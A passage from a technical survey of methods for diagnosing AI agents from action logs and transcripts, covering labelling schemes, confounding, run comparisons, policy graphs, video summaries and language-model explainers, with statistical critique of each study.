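The whole ten-game difference came from one repeated sequence of play. The two versions made the same moves until they reached a board where columns 0, 1, 5 and 6 were legal, and 1 and 5 won immediately. The version without extra rewards played column 1. The version with extra rewards proposed a full column and used up its three attempts, so a fallback rule played column 0 for it, and it went on to lose. In the executed moves, the fallback's move looks like a legal but poor choice by the model. The fallback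 made 8.20% of the moves for the version with extra rewards and 1.35% for the other.

Luan and colleagues replayed the recorded games and replaced the fallback's move with a winning one. The winning move ends the game at once, so they did not have to guess how either player would have continued. This turned 20 recorded losses into wins, but all 20 involved the same board, reached by two trained copies of the agent, so they are effectively one tactical situation. In seven further training runs with different random seeds, the version with extra rewards did better in two, worse in two and equally well in three.

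A fallback that checks for winning moves would fix this situation, but it wouldn't explain why the model kept proposing a full column. To find such cases, engineers have to log the model's proposed action, any retries and the fallback's choice separately from the action the system executes.

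## Studies of action logs from agents on realistic tasks

Rerunning an agent requires an environment that the analyst can reset, and most logs come from runs that are already over. An analyst who has only the log can study only the actions the agent happened to take. For a coding assistant or a web agent, even counting those actions is difficult, because the log is a long text with no fixed list of actions to count.

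### From transcripts to countable actions

The simplest method is to count how often the agent used each tool or command. An early example is the original 2024 analysis of SWE-agent, a language-model agent that repairs software. Its developers grouped frequent command sequences into five categories: reproducing the bug, finding the right file, finding the right line, editing, and submitting. Such counts are easy to produce and hard to dispute, but they omit whatever the agent wrote between commands.

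The alternative is to have people or a language model label each passage of the transcript. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, present a set of labels for this purpose called Act-ONOMY. It has 10 top-level actions, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. The top-level actions fall into three clusters:

- Dealing with the outside world: grounding (exchanging information with users, tools or other agents) and retrieval (looking information up).
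- Thinking and acting: reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding and executing.
- Adapting: reflecting on past steps, learning, and storing or updating memory.

Gao and colleagues derived the categories from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers, guided by an existing theory of how language agents are organised. The categories therefore reflect how researchers write about agents. A language model applies them by picking out passages from the agent's written thoughts and commands in each turn and labelling each passage at all three levels.

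The choice of labels can greatly change the measured distribution of actions. In one run on a bug in the web framework Django, SWE-agent's last turn contained a single command, which submitted the repair. A count of commands would record one submission, making the turn 100% executing. Act-ONOMY gives the turn four labels because the agent concluded that its changes had worked, noted that it ought to test them, recognised that it could not run a Django server, and submitted anyway. Those labels make the turn 25% executing, 50% evaluating and 25% reasoning.

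Because the shares add up to 100%, an agent that writes more appears to execute less. If one agent writes one remark per command and another writes three, executing makes up 50% of the first agent's labels and 25% of the second's, even if they issue identical commands. This makes comparisons between agents hard to interpret. In samples of 100 runs each, Gao and colleagues found that executing made up 29.5% of labels for SWE-agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent, another software-repair system. Reasoning made up 15.7% and 24.0%, respectively. HyperAgent might deliberate more, or its transcripts might contain more of its deliberation.

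HyperAgent's profile also describes only failed attempts, because it had not resolved any of the 100 issues in its sample. A third system, AG2, was solving mathematics problems under instructions to verify its answers, and it had the highest share of evaluating. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks and instructions may explain part of the differences between profiles. To check whether the profiles were stable, they compared separate sets of 25 runs. The median distance was 0.060 to 0.069 between sets from the same agent and 0.149 to 0.244 between sets from different agents, on a scale where zero means identical. Chance therefore does not explain the differences, but the test cannot show how much of them comes from the agents and how much from their tasks.

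### How far labellers agree

A count of labels is only as good as the labelling. Researchers usually measure agreement between labellers with Cohen's κ (kappa), which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gao and colleagues compared two people on 90 passages, a person with each of three language models on 36 passages, and the three models with one another on 10 runs. (For the three models together, the table gives an extension of κ to several labellers.)

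| Level | Two people | A person and a model | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 120 finest categories | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.65 |

The top-level labels are fairly reliable, but at the finest level the two people chose the same label for only 30% of passages. The models agreed with one another far more often than they agreed with a person. This consistency does not guarantee that their labels are correct, because the models used the same codebook and may also interpret passages in similar ways. Their agreement figures are also somewhat inflated, because they cover only passages that all three models had picked out and so omit cases where one model treated a passage as an action and another ignored it.

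Agreement between people was higher in an earlier check of 20 sentences from research papers, with a κ of 0.72 for sub-actions. Raw transcripts are evidently harder to label than researchers' summaries of them.

### Sixteen solved and sixteen unsolved repairs

The Django run failed, and its ending suggested a possible failure mode in which the agent submits a repair after recognising that it cannot be tested. To see whether this recurs, Gao and colleagues applied 2,289 labels to 32 SWE-agent runs, 16 that resolved the issue and 16 that did not.

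| Measure | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting, share of labels over the whole run | 9.8% | 9.1% |
| Reflecting, share of labels in the last three turns | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Runs that recognised a limit and then submitted | 1 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

Agents reflected about equally often in resolved and unresolved runs overall, and only in the last three turns did they reflect more in unresolved runs. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms. The two runs that Gao and colleagues describe in detail have about 3.3 labels per turn, so the last three turns would contain about ten labels. At that rate, an unresolved run would have about one reflecting label in those turns, and about one in every three or four resolved runs would have one.

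The evidence for the submission pattern is weaker. If the pattern were equally common in both groups, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur by chance about one time in three. The evidence also depends on one of the most fine-grained labels, on which people agreed poorly.

A more basic problem is that the resolved and unresolved runs were attempts at different issues. Harder issues are less likely to be resolved, and they also lead to more dead ends, which give an agent more to reflect on. Reflection could therefore be correlated with failure even if it did no harm. This is called *confounding*, where a third factor, here the difficulty of the issue, affects both the behaviour and the outcome.

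Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, once each. It reflects on 10 of the easy tasks and 60 of the hard ones. It solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, whether it reflects or not.

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 9 of 10 | 18 of 60 | 27 of 70 (39%) |
| Without reflection | 81 of 90 | 12 of 40 | 93 of 130 (72%) |

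An analyst who saw only the last column would find a gap of 33 percentage points and might advise the engineer to suppress reflection. If reflection raised success by 5 points on both kinds of task, the overall rate with reflection would still be only 44%, and following the advice would make the agent worse. Labelling more runs would not help, because the gap would persist. The analyst needs to compare runs of equal difficulty, and the surest way is to compare runs of the same task.

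### Slow and fast failures

An analyst can check whether the agent broke certain rules in each run instead of counting every action. Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-5 read complete transcripts and mark each run against six rules, such as choosing a suitable tool, keeping to a plan and tracking the current state. They did not tell GPT-5 whether the run had succeeded, though a transcript often makes that clear.

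One set of runs tested OpenAI's o4-mini as the agent on the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Errors in tracking the state were most strongly associated with failure. The judge found them in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Of the runs with such an error, 37.5% succeeded, compared with 73.5% of the others. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this as a slow failure, in which the agent's record of the situation gradually becomes less accurate until it takes an action that cannot be corrected.

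The second set came from AssistantBench, where a GPT-4.1 agent searched the web to answer questions. The judge found a poor choice of tool in 48.4% of failed runs and in no successful ones. The paper calls this a fast failure because one wrong choice can make the run fail.

Both findings rest on small samples. The τ-bench percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes. If state errors had no link with failure, they would be this much more common in failed runs about 1.7% of the time. But with six rules tested, the chance that at least one would show such a difference is about 10%. On AssistantBench, only 2 of the 33 runs succeeded. The judge found a poor choice of tool in 15 runs, so two runs picked at random would both lack this error 29% of the time.

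The distinction between slow and fast is also an interpretation. The judge marked whole runs, so the percentages can't be used to tell when an error occurred or how quickly it did damage. The tasks again differed between successful and failed runs. A booking with several passengers and changes of plan gives the agent more to keep track of and more ways to fail. The same reasoning may explain why τ-bench runs with incorrect tool calls succeeded more often (70%) than runs without them (57%). Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these errors were minor and that the agents making them may have been attempting more complex interactions.

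They compared this approach with *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributes to a prediction. They first applied feature attribution to a program that sorts job advertisements into IT and other work. The ranking of influential words changed little when they slightly altered the text (rank correlation 0.86). An agent's run has no single prediction to explain, so they trained a simple statistical model to predict success on τ-bench from the six marks and applied attribution to that model. Following the user's intent, tracking the state and calling tools correctly ranked as most important.

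Such a ranking summarises many runs, so an engineer cannot use it to find out what went wrong in one of them, whereas the judge's marks point to a rule that the agent broke in that run. The paper's case for analysing traces rests on this difference. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the attribution method had to use marks produced by the trace analysis, and nobody checked those marks against known causes of failure. Chaduvula and colleagues describe their conclusions as primarily correlational.

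### Comparing runs of the same task

Language-model agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers can hold difficulty fixed by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. In ten attempts per task, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so roughly 42% of tasks had both successful and failed runs.

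A language model received several runs of the same task, each marked as a success or failure, with a description of what had changed on the screen and the agent's reasoning at each step. It looked for the points where the runs diverged, then wrote a plan and a list of things to do and avoid. The agent attempted the task again with this advice, and a second round refined the advice. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved in all three of its runs.

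| Agent | No advice | First advice | Refined advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |

The new attempts are an intervention, so they test the comparison more directly than a correlation could. The advice helped GPT-5, which reliably solved a net 27 more tasks after refinement. But the first round of advice made Claude's results worse. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect this happened because Claude prefers to solve tasks by writing code. Code can change files without changing the screen, so the descriptions may have left out the steps that separated success from failure. That would be the same kind of problem as counting commands and ignoring thoughts, since comparing runs can't reveal a difference that the record omits.

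It is hard to tell from the gains which part of the advice mattered. When every run had failed, the language model had no successful run for comparison and relied on the attempt that had come closest. The agents also repeated the same tasks, so the experiment shows that the advice helped with those tasks but not whether it would help with others.

Comparing runs of the same task does not remove every confounder either. Many OSWorld instructions are ambiguous, but the program that grades the result accepts only one reading. Two runs may differ because the agent interpreted the request in two reasonable ways, and a comparison would wrongly treat one of them as a mistake. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the grading program checked, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved three times out of three rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They therefore used the rewritten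 instructions in the experiment with advice. Superficial changes to the screen between runs also had an effect, reducing Claude's share from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Even between two runs of an unambiguous task, most differences in the action counts may result from a single early mistake, as when the warehouse robot waited because it had taken a wrong turn. Comparing finished runs cannot separate the mistake from its effects.

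### When every attempt fails

On the hardest tasks, an agent has no successful run to compare its failures with, but an analyst might still hope to rank the failures by how far the agent got. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* while training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One of their environments was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household jobs such as heating an object and putting it away. They report that the untrained model gave most of its probability to actions that were repeated or had little effect, and too little to actions that would change the state of the house.

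They measured this with the share of steps that led to an observation the agent had not yet met in that run:

coverage = (number of different observations − 1) / number of actions

An agent that receives 21 different observations in 50 actions has a coverage of 0.4, while one that alternates between two observations has 0.02. Unlike action coverage in the bandit experiments, this measure depends on the states the agent reaches.

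Some coverage is necessary for success because a run must pass through the required states to finish the task. But Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can meet this requirement and still be in the wrong room with the wrong object. To test whether higher coverage means that a failed run was closer to success, they took 246 pairs of failed runs and let the agent continue each one for 25 more steps. The agent then succeeded in 11 of the higher-coverage runs (4.47%) and 8 of the others (3.25%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

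Coverage was nevertheless useful in training. When all eight attempts at a task failed, GRPO and similar methods had nothing to learn from, so Yang and colleagues used differences in coverage instead. With one training method, this raised the smaller model's success rate from 86.7% to 92.2%. Replacing coverage with random scores gave 83.6%, so having just any difference to learn from was not enough. Rewarding any change of observation, even to one already seen, shifted the model's action probabilities more than coverage did but led to less success. The size of a shift in the action distribution is therefore a poor guide to whether the shift is an improvement.

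### Experiment counts and correct diagnoses

A simulation with a known answer lets researchers examine more closely what action counts can explain. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven language models investigate artificial organisms. Each organism was a network of 20 invented genes that controlled three measurable traits, with one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe the traits. It then had to name the fault and commit to that answer before proposing a treatment.

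All the models were better at treating than at diagnosing. Claude Opus 4.6 restored 20 out of 20 medium-difficulty organisms to health but scored only 55% for diagnosis, because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault elsewhere. Each model investigated each of the study's 60 organisms once, for a total of 420 sessions.

| Model | Experiments per session | Rate of testing a target in both directions | Correct diagnoses |
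|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 24.1 | 0.20 | 53% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 0.26 | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 21.5 | 0.36 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.3 | 0.43 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.1 | 0.23 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 0.37 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 7.4 | 0.23 | 7% |

Models that ran more experiments mostly diagnosed better, but this relationship disappeared within each model. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median led to a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer. General ability confounds the comparison across models, since a more capable model may both experiment more and reason better, so the weaker models did not necessarily do worse because they gave up too soon.

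Comparing sessions within a model removes that confounder but brings back differences in difficulty between organisms. Each model had only one session with each organism, so its long and short sessions involved different organisms. If agents experiment more when an organism is puzzling, the difficulty of those organisms could hide a real benefit from the extra experiments. Repeated sessions with the same model and organism would separate the effect of experimenting more from the effect of difficulty.

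Gogleva and colleagues next asked whether the available experiments were enough to identify the fault. They could simulate every possible fault, so they could work out which experiments would give different results under the true fault and under an alternative that fitted the organism's initial symptoms. The available experiments were sufficient in 53 of the 60 organisms. Agents chose experiments that separated the true fault from an alternative 24.1% of the time, slightly more often than the 19.2% expected from random choice. They ran at least one such experiment before committing to a diagnosis in 91% of the relevant sessions, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis.

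The 91% is close to what chance would produce, since at a rate of 19.2%, eleven random experiments would include at least one of these about 90% of the time. In some organisms an agent also needed a separate experiment to test each alternative, so one informative result was not always enough to identify the cause. Still, some sessions contained ample evidence. In one, an agent tested a gene in three ways and every result counted against it, but fourteen experiments later the agent named that gene as the cause.

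When an agent had tested the truly faulty component in both directions, for instance by raising and lowering the same gene, it diagnosed the fault in 71% of sessions. The figure was 4% when it had tested that component in only one direction, and zero when it had never tested it. Even so, testing everything in both directions may not improve diagnosis. In the table, DeepSeek V3 tested in both directions at the highest rate but diagnosed only 22% of faults, while Opus did so at the lowest rate and diagnosed the most. A simple program that blocked and boosted every gene scored only 10% for diagnosis on the medium organisms. Gogleva and colleagues note that agents which already suspect the right gene may be more likely to test it thoroughly, in which case the testing would be a result of good reasoning rather than a cause of it. An analyst also can't use the pattern to spot a bad diagnosis in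 practice, because computing it requires knowing the true fault.

To find out where the reasoning broke down, they stopped using the agents' own sessions and gave all seven models the same 43 experimental records, nearly all from Opus. This holds both the organism and the evidence fixed. They then removed help in stages:

1. With two candidate faults and the results that each would predict for every experiment, the models picked the right fault in 88% to 100% of cases.
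2. With the two candidates but no predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. Tossing a coin between the candidates would give 50%.
3. With neither candidates nor predictions, accuracy was between 37% and 77%.

The sharp fall at the second stage suggests that the models can find and interpret a decisive result but struggle to work out what results each possible fault would produce. That requires knowing how the genes affect one another, which the models were not told. The evidence each model gathered also mattered. In their own sessions on these organisms, their accuracy had ranged from 9% to 58%, so even the weakest did much better with someone else's record. Counting the experiments would not have revealed either difficulty.

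### Doses in hospital records

Confounding is hardest to deal with when nobody can safely repeat the task, as in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, and researchers have used hospital records to train policies that recommend doses. Testing an unproven policy on patients would be dangerous. One alternative, which is still open to confounding, is to compare the policy's recommendations with the doses that clinicians gave and check whether patients did better where the two agreed.

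Suppose the records cover 1,000 mild cases, of whom 10% died, and 1,000 severe cases, of whom 50% died. Clinicians gave a vasopressor to 100 of the mild cases and 900 of the severe ones, and the drug had no effect on mortality. A policy that never recommends the drug would match the clinicians' decisions in 900 mild and 100 severe cases, with 140 deaths, and differ from them in the other 1,000 cases, with 460 deaths. Mortality is therefore 14% where clinicians followed the policy and 46% where they did not, even though the drug had no effect. If the drug had instead lowered mortality in severe cases from 50% to 45%, the figures would be 14% and 41.5%, and the policy of never giving it would still look far better.

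A learning algorithm can make the same mistake if its inputs do not fully capture how ill a patient is. It may find that patients on high doses often die and learn to avoid high doses. Comparing the policy's doses with the clinicians' at each level of severity could expose this, because a policy that withholds treatment from the sickest patients would stand out. The clinicians serve as the reference policy, but their doses are not known to be the best, so a disagreement identifies cases for a doctor to review and does not by itself prove a fault. The comparison also depends on how well the records measure severity. If clinicians raised the dose because a patient looked worse than the recorded measurements suggested, two patients with identical records may have had very different chances of survival.

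## How well people and language models diagnose agents from behaviour

If a policy withholds vasopressors from the sickest patients, a table of its doses shows this, but a doctor still has to recognise the problem. A diagnosis can fail because the log has no evidence of the fault, because the explanation leaves it out, or because the reader misses it. To test the reader, an experimenter has to give people or language models an explanation of an agent with a known fault and ask them what is wrong.

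### Policy graphs

A *policy graph* condenses a log into a network of states that an analyst can query. Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, built such graphs for pairs of agents that cook together in the video game Overcooked, adapting queries that Hayes and Shah had introduced in 2017. The graph takes four steps to build:

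1. Describe each state by a few *predicates*, which are simple statements such as "the agent is holding an onion".
2. Run the agent many times and record each state, action and next state in these terms.
3. Make each distinct description a node, and draw an edge between two nodes for each action that led from one to the other.
4. Label the edge with the share of visits to the first node in which the agent took that action and arrived at the second. The shares on all the edges leaving a node add up to 1.

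Suppose an analyst describes the warehouse robot's 1,000 logged decisions with three predicates. Six of the eight possible combinations occur.

| Beneath an ordered shelf | Another robot alongside | Carrying a shelf | Lift | Wait | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 55 | 3 |
| Yes | No | No | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| No | No | No | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 10 | 40 |
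| No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 250 |

Each row is a node. If 5 of the 55 waits in the first row ended with the other robot driving away, an edge labelled "wait" runs from the first row to the second with a probability of 5/60, or about 0.08. The analyst can put three questions to the graph:

- "What do you do in these states?" averages the conditional action distribution over the chosen nodes, weighted by how often the agent visited them. Beneath an ordered shelf, the robot lifts with probability 0.6 × 2/60 + 0.4 × 38/40 = 0.40.
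- "When do you do this?" lists the nodes where an action is the most frequent one. For lifting, the list contains only the second row.
- "Why not that?" looks for similar nodes where the other action is the most frequent, and lists how they differ from the node in question. For lifting in the first row, it finds the second row and a single difference, the absence of another robot.

The last answer is the hypothesis the analyst reached earlier by splitting the counts, and it needs the same test. If other robots are alongside mostly in narrow aisles, the aisle could be stopping the robot from lifting.

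### What is lost when unlike states are merged

If the analyst leaves out the predicate about the other robot, the first two rows merge into one node with 40 lifts, 55 waits and 5 moves. Waiting is the most frequent action in that node, so the query "When do you lift?" returns an empty list. The average policy entropy beneath an ordered shelf rises from 0.41 to 1.22 bits (counting all moves as one action), which makes the robot look undecided even though it is nearly always decisive.

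Predictions over several steps also become less accurate. In the merged graph, a robot that arrives beneath the shelf has a 0.84 probability of lifting it within five decisions, but the real probability is 0.14 if another robot stays alongside.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues measured this kind of loss by building *surrogate agents*, which choose their actions from the graph, and comparing their scores with those of the original agents. They recorded 1,500 games in each of five kitchen layouts. Some surrogates sampled from the recorded action probabilities, while others always took the most frequent action. In one layout where the cooks can block each other, the sampling surrogates scored almost as well as the originals, but the others failed. In a layout that divides the cooks and forces them to cooperate, the surrogates scored well only with a predicate for the partner's position.

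In two easier layouts, always taking the most frequent action consistently beat the original agents. The graph may therefore have removed the occasional mistakes that someone diagnosing those agents is looking for. Agents with similar scores can also behave differently. In the group's earlier pole-balancing test, the original agent succeeded in 78.65% of runs and the surrogate in 78.16%, but the rank correlation between their cart movements was only 0.26.

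Adding predicates reduces the merging but makes the graph harder to read. The ten predicates for Overcooked allow 37,324,800 descriptions, and the largest graph contained 8,566 of them. When Domènech i Vila and colleagues queried one graph for when the agent performs "interact", the action for picking up and putting down objects, they got a list of 159 states.

Even a short answer can leave the reader to work out most of the explanation. Domènech i Vila and colleagues asked why a cook holding a dish had not moved up. The query returned a state in which the cook would have moved up, where the pot, the serving counter and the nearest soup were all in different directions. The answer does not single out the soup, so a reader could only guess that the cook heads for the nearest one. The researchers concede that such output is arguably not an explanation by itself, and they did not test whether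 readers could use it to find a fault.

### Clips of important moments

A short video is easier to take in than 159 states, but someone has to choose what to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select moments in which the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own estimates of long-term reward:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

If the warehouse robot assigns a value of 1 to lifting and 0 to waiting, the state has an importance of 1. If it assigns 0.90 to passing a pillar on the left and 0.89 to passing it on the right, the importance is 0.01. The program runs 50 games and keeps the five most important states, each as a 40-step clip that includes the ten steps after that state. A second version avoids repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar clip already chosen and keeping the more important of the two.

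Participants watched summaries of agents that played Ms. Pac-Man with varying skill, then chose one to play on their behalf. They picked the better agent significantly more often with these summaries than with clips of random moments or of the start of play, and they also rated the summaries more helpful. They chose correctly even more often with a version of the summaries that avoids repetition. But the task measures a simpler judgement than diagnosis, because a participant can choose the better player without knowing what the worse one does wrong.

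The selection rule can also miss the fault. Suppose the warehouse robot wrongly values every action at 0.3 when another robot is alongside. The importance of that state is then zero, so the summary will leave out the moments an engineer needs to see. The rule also requires the agent's value estimates, which an ordinary action log doesn't contain.

Comparing two agents using separate summaries is also difficult because the summaries may show them in different situations. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) therefore build summaries around the disagreements between two policies. This resembles comparing the robot with the planner in the same states.

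### Three Frogger players and a planted fault

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people could judge both how good an agent is and where it struggles. They trained three agents to play Frogger, a video game in which the player guides frogs across a road and then over a river by jumping on logs. They recorded 2,000 games with each agent.

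| Agent | Design | Average level | Deaths in the river | Deaths by car | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Tuned to play well | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | Sees cars from too far away | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | Loses 10,000 points for dying in the river instead of 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The fear-water agent also began training with low expectations of reward, which discouraged it from exploring. It learned to cross the road but never to jump onto a log, so it stayed on the grass by the river until a car hit it or its moves ran out.

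Sequeira and Gervasio defined several kinds of interesting moment:

- Frequent and infrequent situations are those that the agent met most and least often.
- Certain and uncertain situations are those where the agent's action counts are concentrated or spread out. The measure is the entropy of the counts divided by its maximum, so the earlier robot with 1.5 bits out of a possible 2.58 would score 0.58.
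- Favourable and adverse situations have a value at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every situation the agent has seen follow them.
- A sequence runs from an adverse situation to a favourable one by the most likely route, weighted by the value at its end.

They calculated these from training games as well as later ones, so an "uncertain" situation may be one where the agent merely experimented early on. The clips came only from games after training. Most summaries joined four clips of about five seconds each, and faded in and out to draw attention to the key moment.

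Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and kept the answers of 77. Each person saw 6 of 11 types of summary, with all three agents side by side, and was told the agents were "players". Participants marked where each player spent time and where it needed practice, and rated whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers compared these answers with the agents' records using a measure related to KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. The table gives some of the results for where each agent needed practice.

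| Clips in the summary | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable only | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Adverse only | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Infrequent only | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| One sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

No type of summary worked for every agent. Clips of favourable moments hid the high-vision agent's difficulties, while clips of adverse moments made the optimised agent look worse than it was. A mixture of frequent and infrequent situations worked well for both of these agents. Showing one clip of every kind worked less well, perhaps because the variety confused people.

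The results also depended on what participants were asked. When they saw only clips of frequent situations, their ratings of how far each agent could get closely matched the agents' relative performance (a divergence of 0.00), but their ratings of which agents needed help did not (0.73).

Participants generally thought that the fear-water agent needed practice everywhere. They could see that it had a problem but failed to locate the problem at the river's edge. This is the study's most direct evidence about diagnosis, but the scores in the table measure diagnosis poorly. Sequeira and Gervasio used deaths in each region as the correct answer, and this agent had no deaths in the river because it never jumped, so a participant who correctly marked the river would have made the score worse.

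The comparison for overall ability has a different flaw. With every summary, the fear-water agent's distance from the correct answer is 0.98 or 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. The agent reached only level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so its record has no spread. The measure then gives a distance close to the maximum if people's ratings vary at all, even if their average rating is right.

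### Expert analysts and satisfaction with a tool

People who train agents for a living might do better, especially if they can explore the record themselves. *VISITOR* (Metz, Bykovets and colleagues, 2023) presents a visual tool for them with four linked displays. The first three are a map that groups similar states and traces the agent's path through them, a plot of reward over time, and a list of agents with summary statistics. Selecting a moment opens the fourth, which shows the game screen and the probability of each action, with the chosen action highlighted. The tool can also display network activations and the parts of the input that influenced a decision, so it combines behavioural and internal explanations.

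Eight machine learning experts took part in a two-stage evaluation on three Atari games. Six used the first version, then two of them and two newcomers used the improved version. The experts had about 20 minutes for each game. The table shows how many found each problem or feature.

| Game | What the experts had to find | Experts who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Key events, such as breaking through the wall | 8 of 8 |
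| Breakout | Narrow misses caused by an imprecise last move | 6 of 8 |
| Breakout | A change that prevents some of these misses | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | The need to refill oxygen | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest | The need to collect divers before refilling | 2 of 5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Why the agents stop earning reward | 6 of 6 |

The modified Breakout agent always took the most probable action instead of sampling from the action distribution. A sampling agent occasionally makes an unlikely move just before the ball arrives, and an analyst can check the displayed action probabilities to see whether such a move caused a miss.

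The tool's contribution to these diagnoses is hard to judge because no comparison group worked from videos and reward curves alone, and the study leader could suggest features and review intermediate results. Eight people are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since 6 out of 8 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. A study would need nearly 60 experts in each group to distinguish a 75% success rate with the tool from 50% without it, with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

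The five experts who worked on Seaquest rated the tool's general usefulness at 6 out of 7, although only two of them noticed the need to collect divers. These ratings measure satisfaction, which can be high even when users have missed something, because they don't know they missed it.

Confidence has the same weakness. In the Frogger study, participants were most confident after watching a single sequence, but several other summaries led to more accurate answers about where the agents needed practice. Amir and Amir recorded which agent people chose as well as their ratings. The two measures agreed in that experiment, but an engineer who has only ratings cannot assume that they match the choices people would make.

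### Language models that justify wrong actions

Some proposed systems have a language model explain each of an agent's actions in a sentence, so that people don't have to interpret the behaviour themselves. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, and a version of Gemini. The simulated agent tracked hourly electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. The language model received the agent's beliefs before and after the latest reading, the reading itself, the forecast, the gap between supply and demand, and the chosen action.

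An action counted as wrong if it went in the opposite direction from the next change in demand and the agent's own planner gave a better score to an action in the other direction. For example, cutting generation just before demand rises would be wrong if the planner had rated an increase more highly. Each model explained 20 such actions.

| Model | Wrong actions it justified | 95% confidence interval |
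|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| Gemini | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but all three justified most of the wrong actions. They typically described the action as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast, and the figures they cited were correct.

Problems with the definition of a wrong action weaken this result. Raval and colleagues describe an agent that chooses whichever action its planner scores best, so it is unclear how an alternative could have scored better. They wrote down the definition only after the experiment and cannot confirm that every case meets it. They also have no record of how they selected the 20 cases.

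The first condition also relies on hindsight. If the forecast showed falling demand, "the agent cut generation because it expected demand to fall" accurately explains the action, even though the action turned out badly. An explainer can be right about why the agent acted and still fail to warn the operator that the action was a mistake. A study has to measure the accuracy of explanations separately from whether they warn operators of mistakes.

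Raval and colleagues also worded their prompt in a way that encouraged justification. They asked why the agent had chosen the action, presented the action as deliberate, and told the model to focus on practical implications instead of mathematics. They acknowledge this and did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the state. The judges of coding agents likewise often marked a "first mistake" in successful runs. Language models may therefore tend to accept a question's premise. A fair test would mix right and wrong actions and count both missed errors and false alarms.

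In a second experiment, Raval and colleagues added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten hours. None of the 30 explanations from this period mentioned that the readings might be wrong. The explainers may not have had enough information to tell, because they saw one step at a time and the agent's ordinary error was already about 400 megawatts. In the example printed in the paper, the false reading is only 480 megawatts above the forecast. Raval and colleagues did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the change, so it is unclear whether the explainers missed a detectable fault or the fault was too small to detect. They also did not test whether human operators would have been misled by the explanations or noticed the problem.

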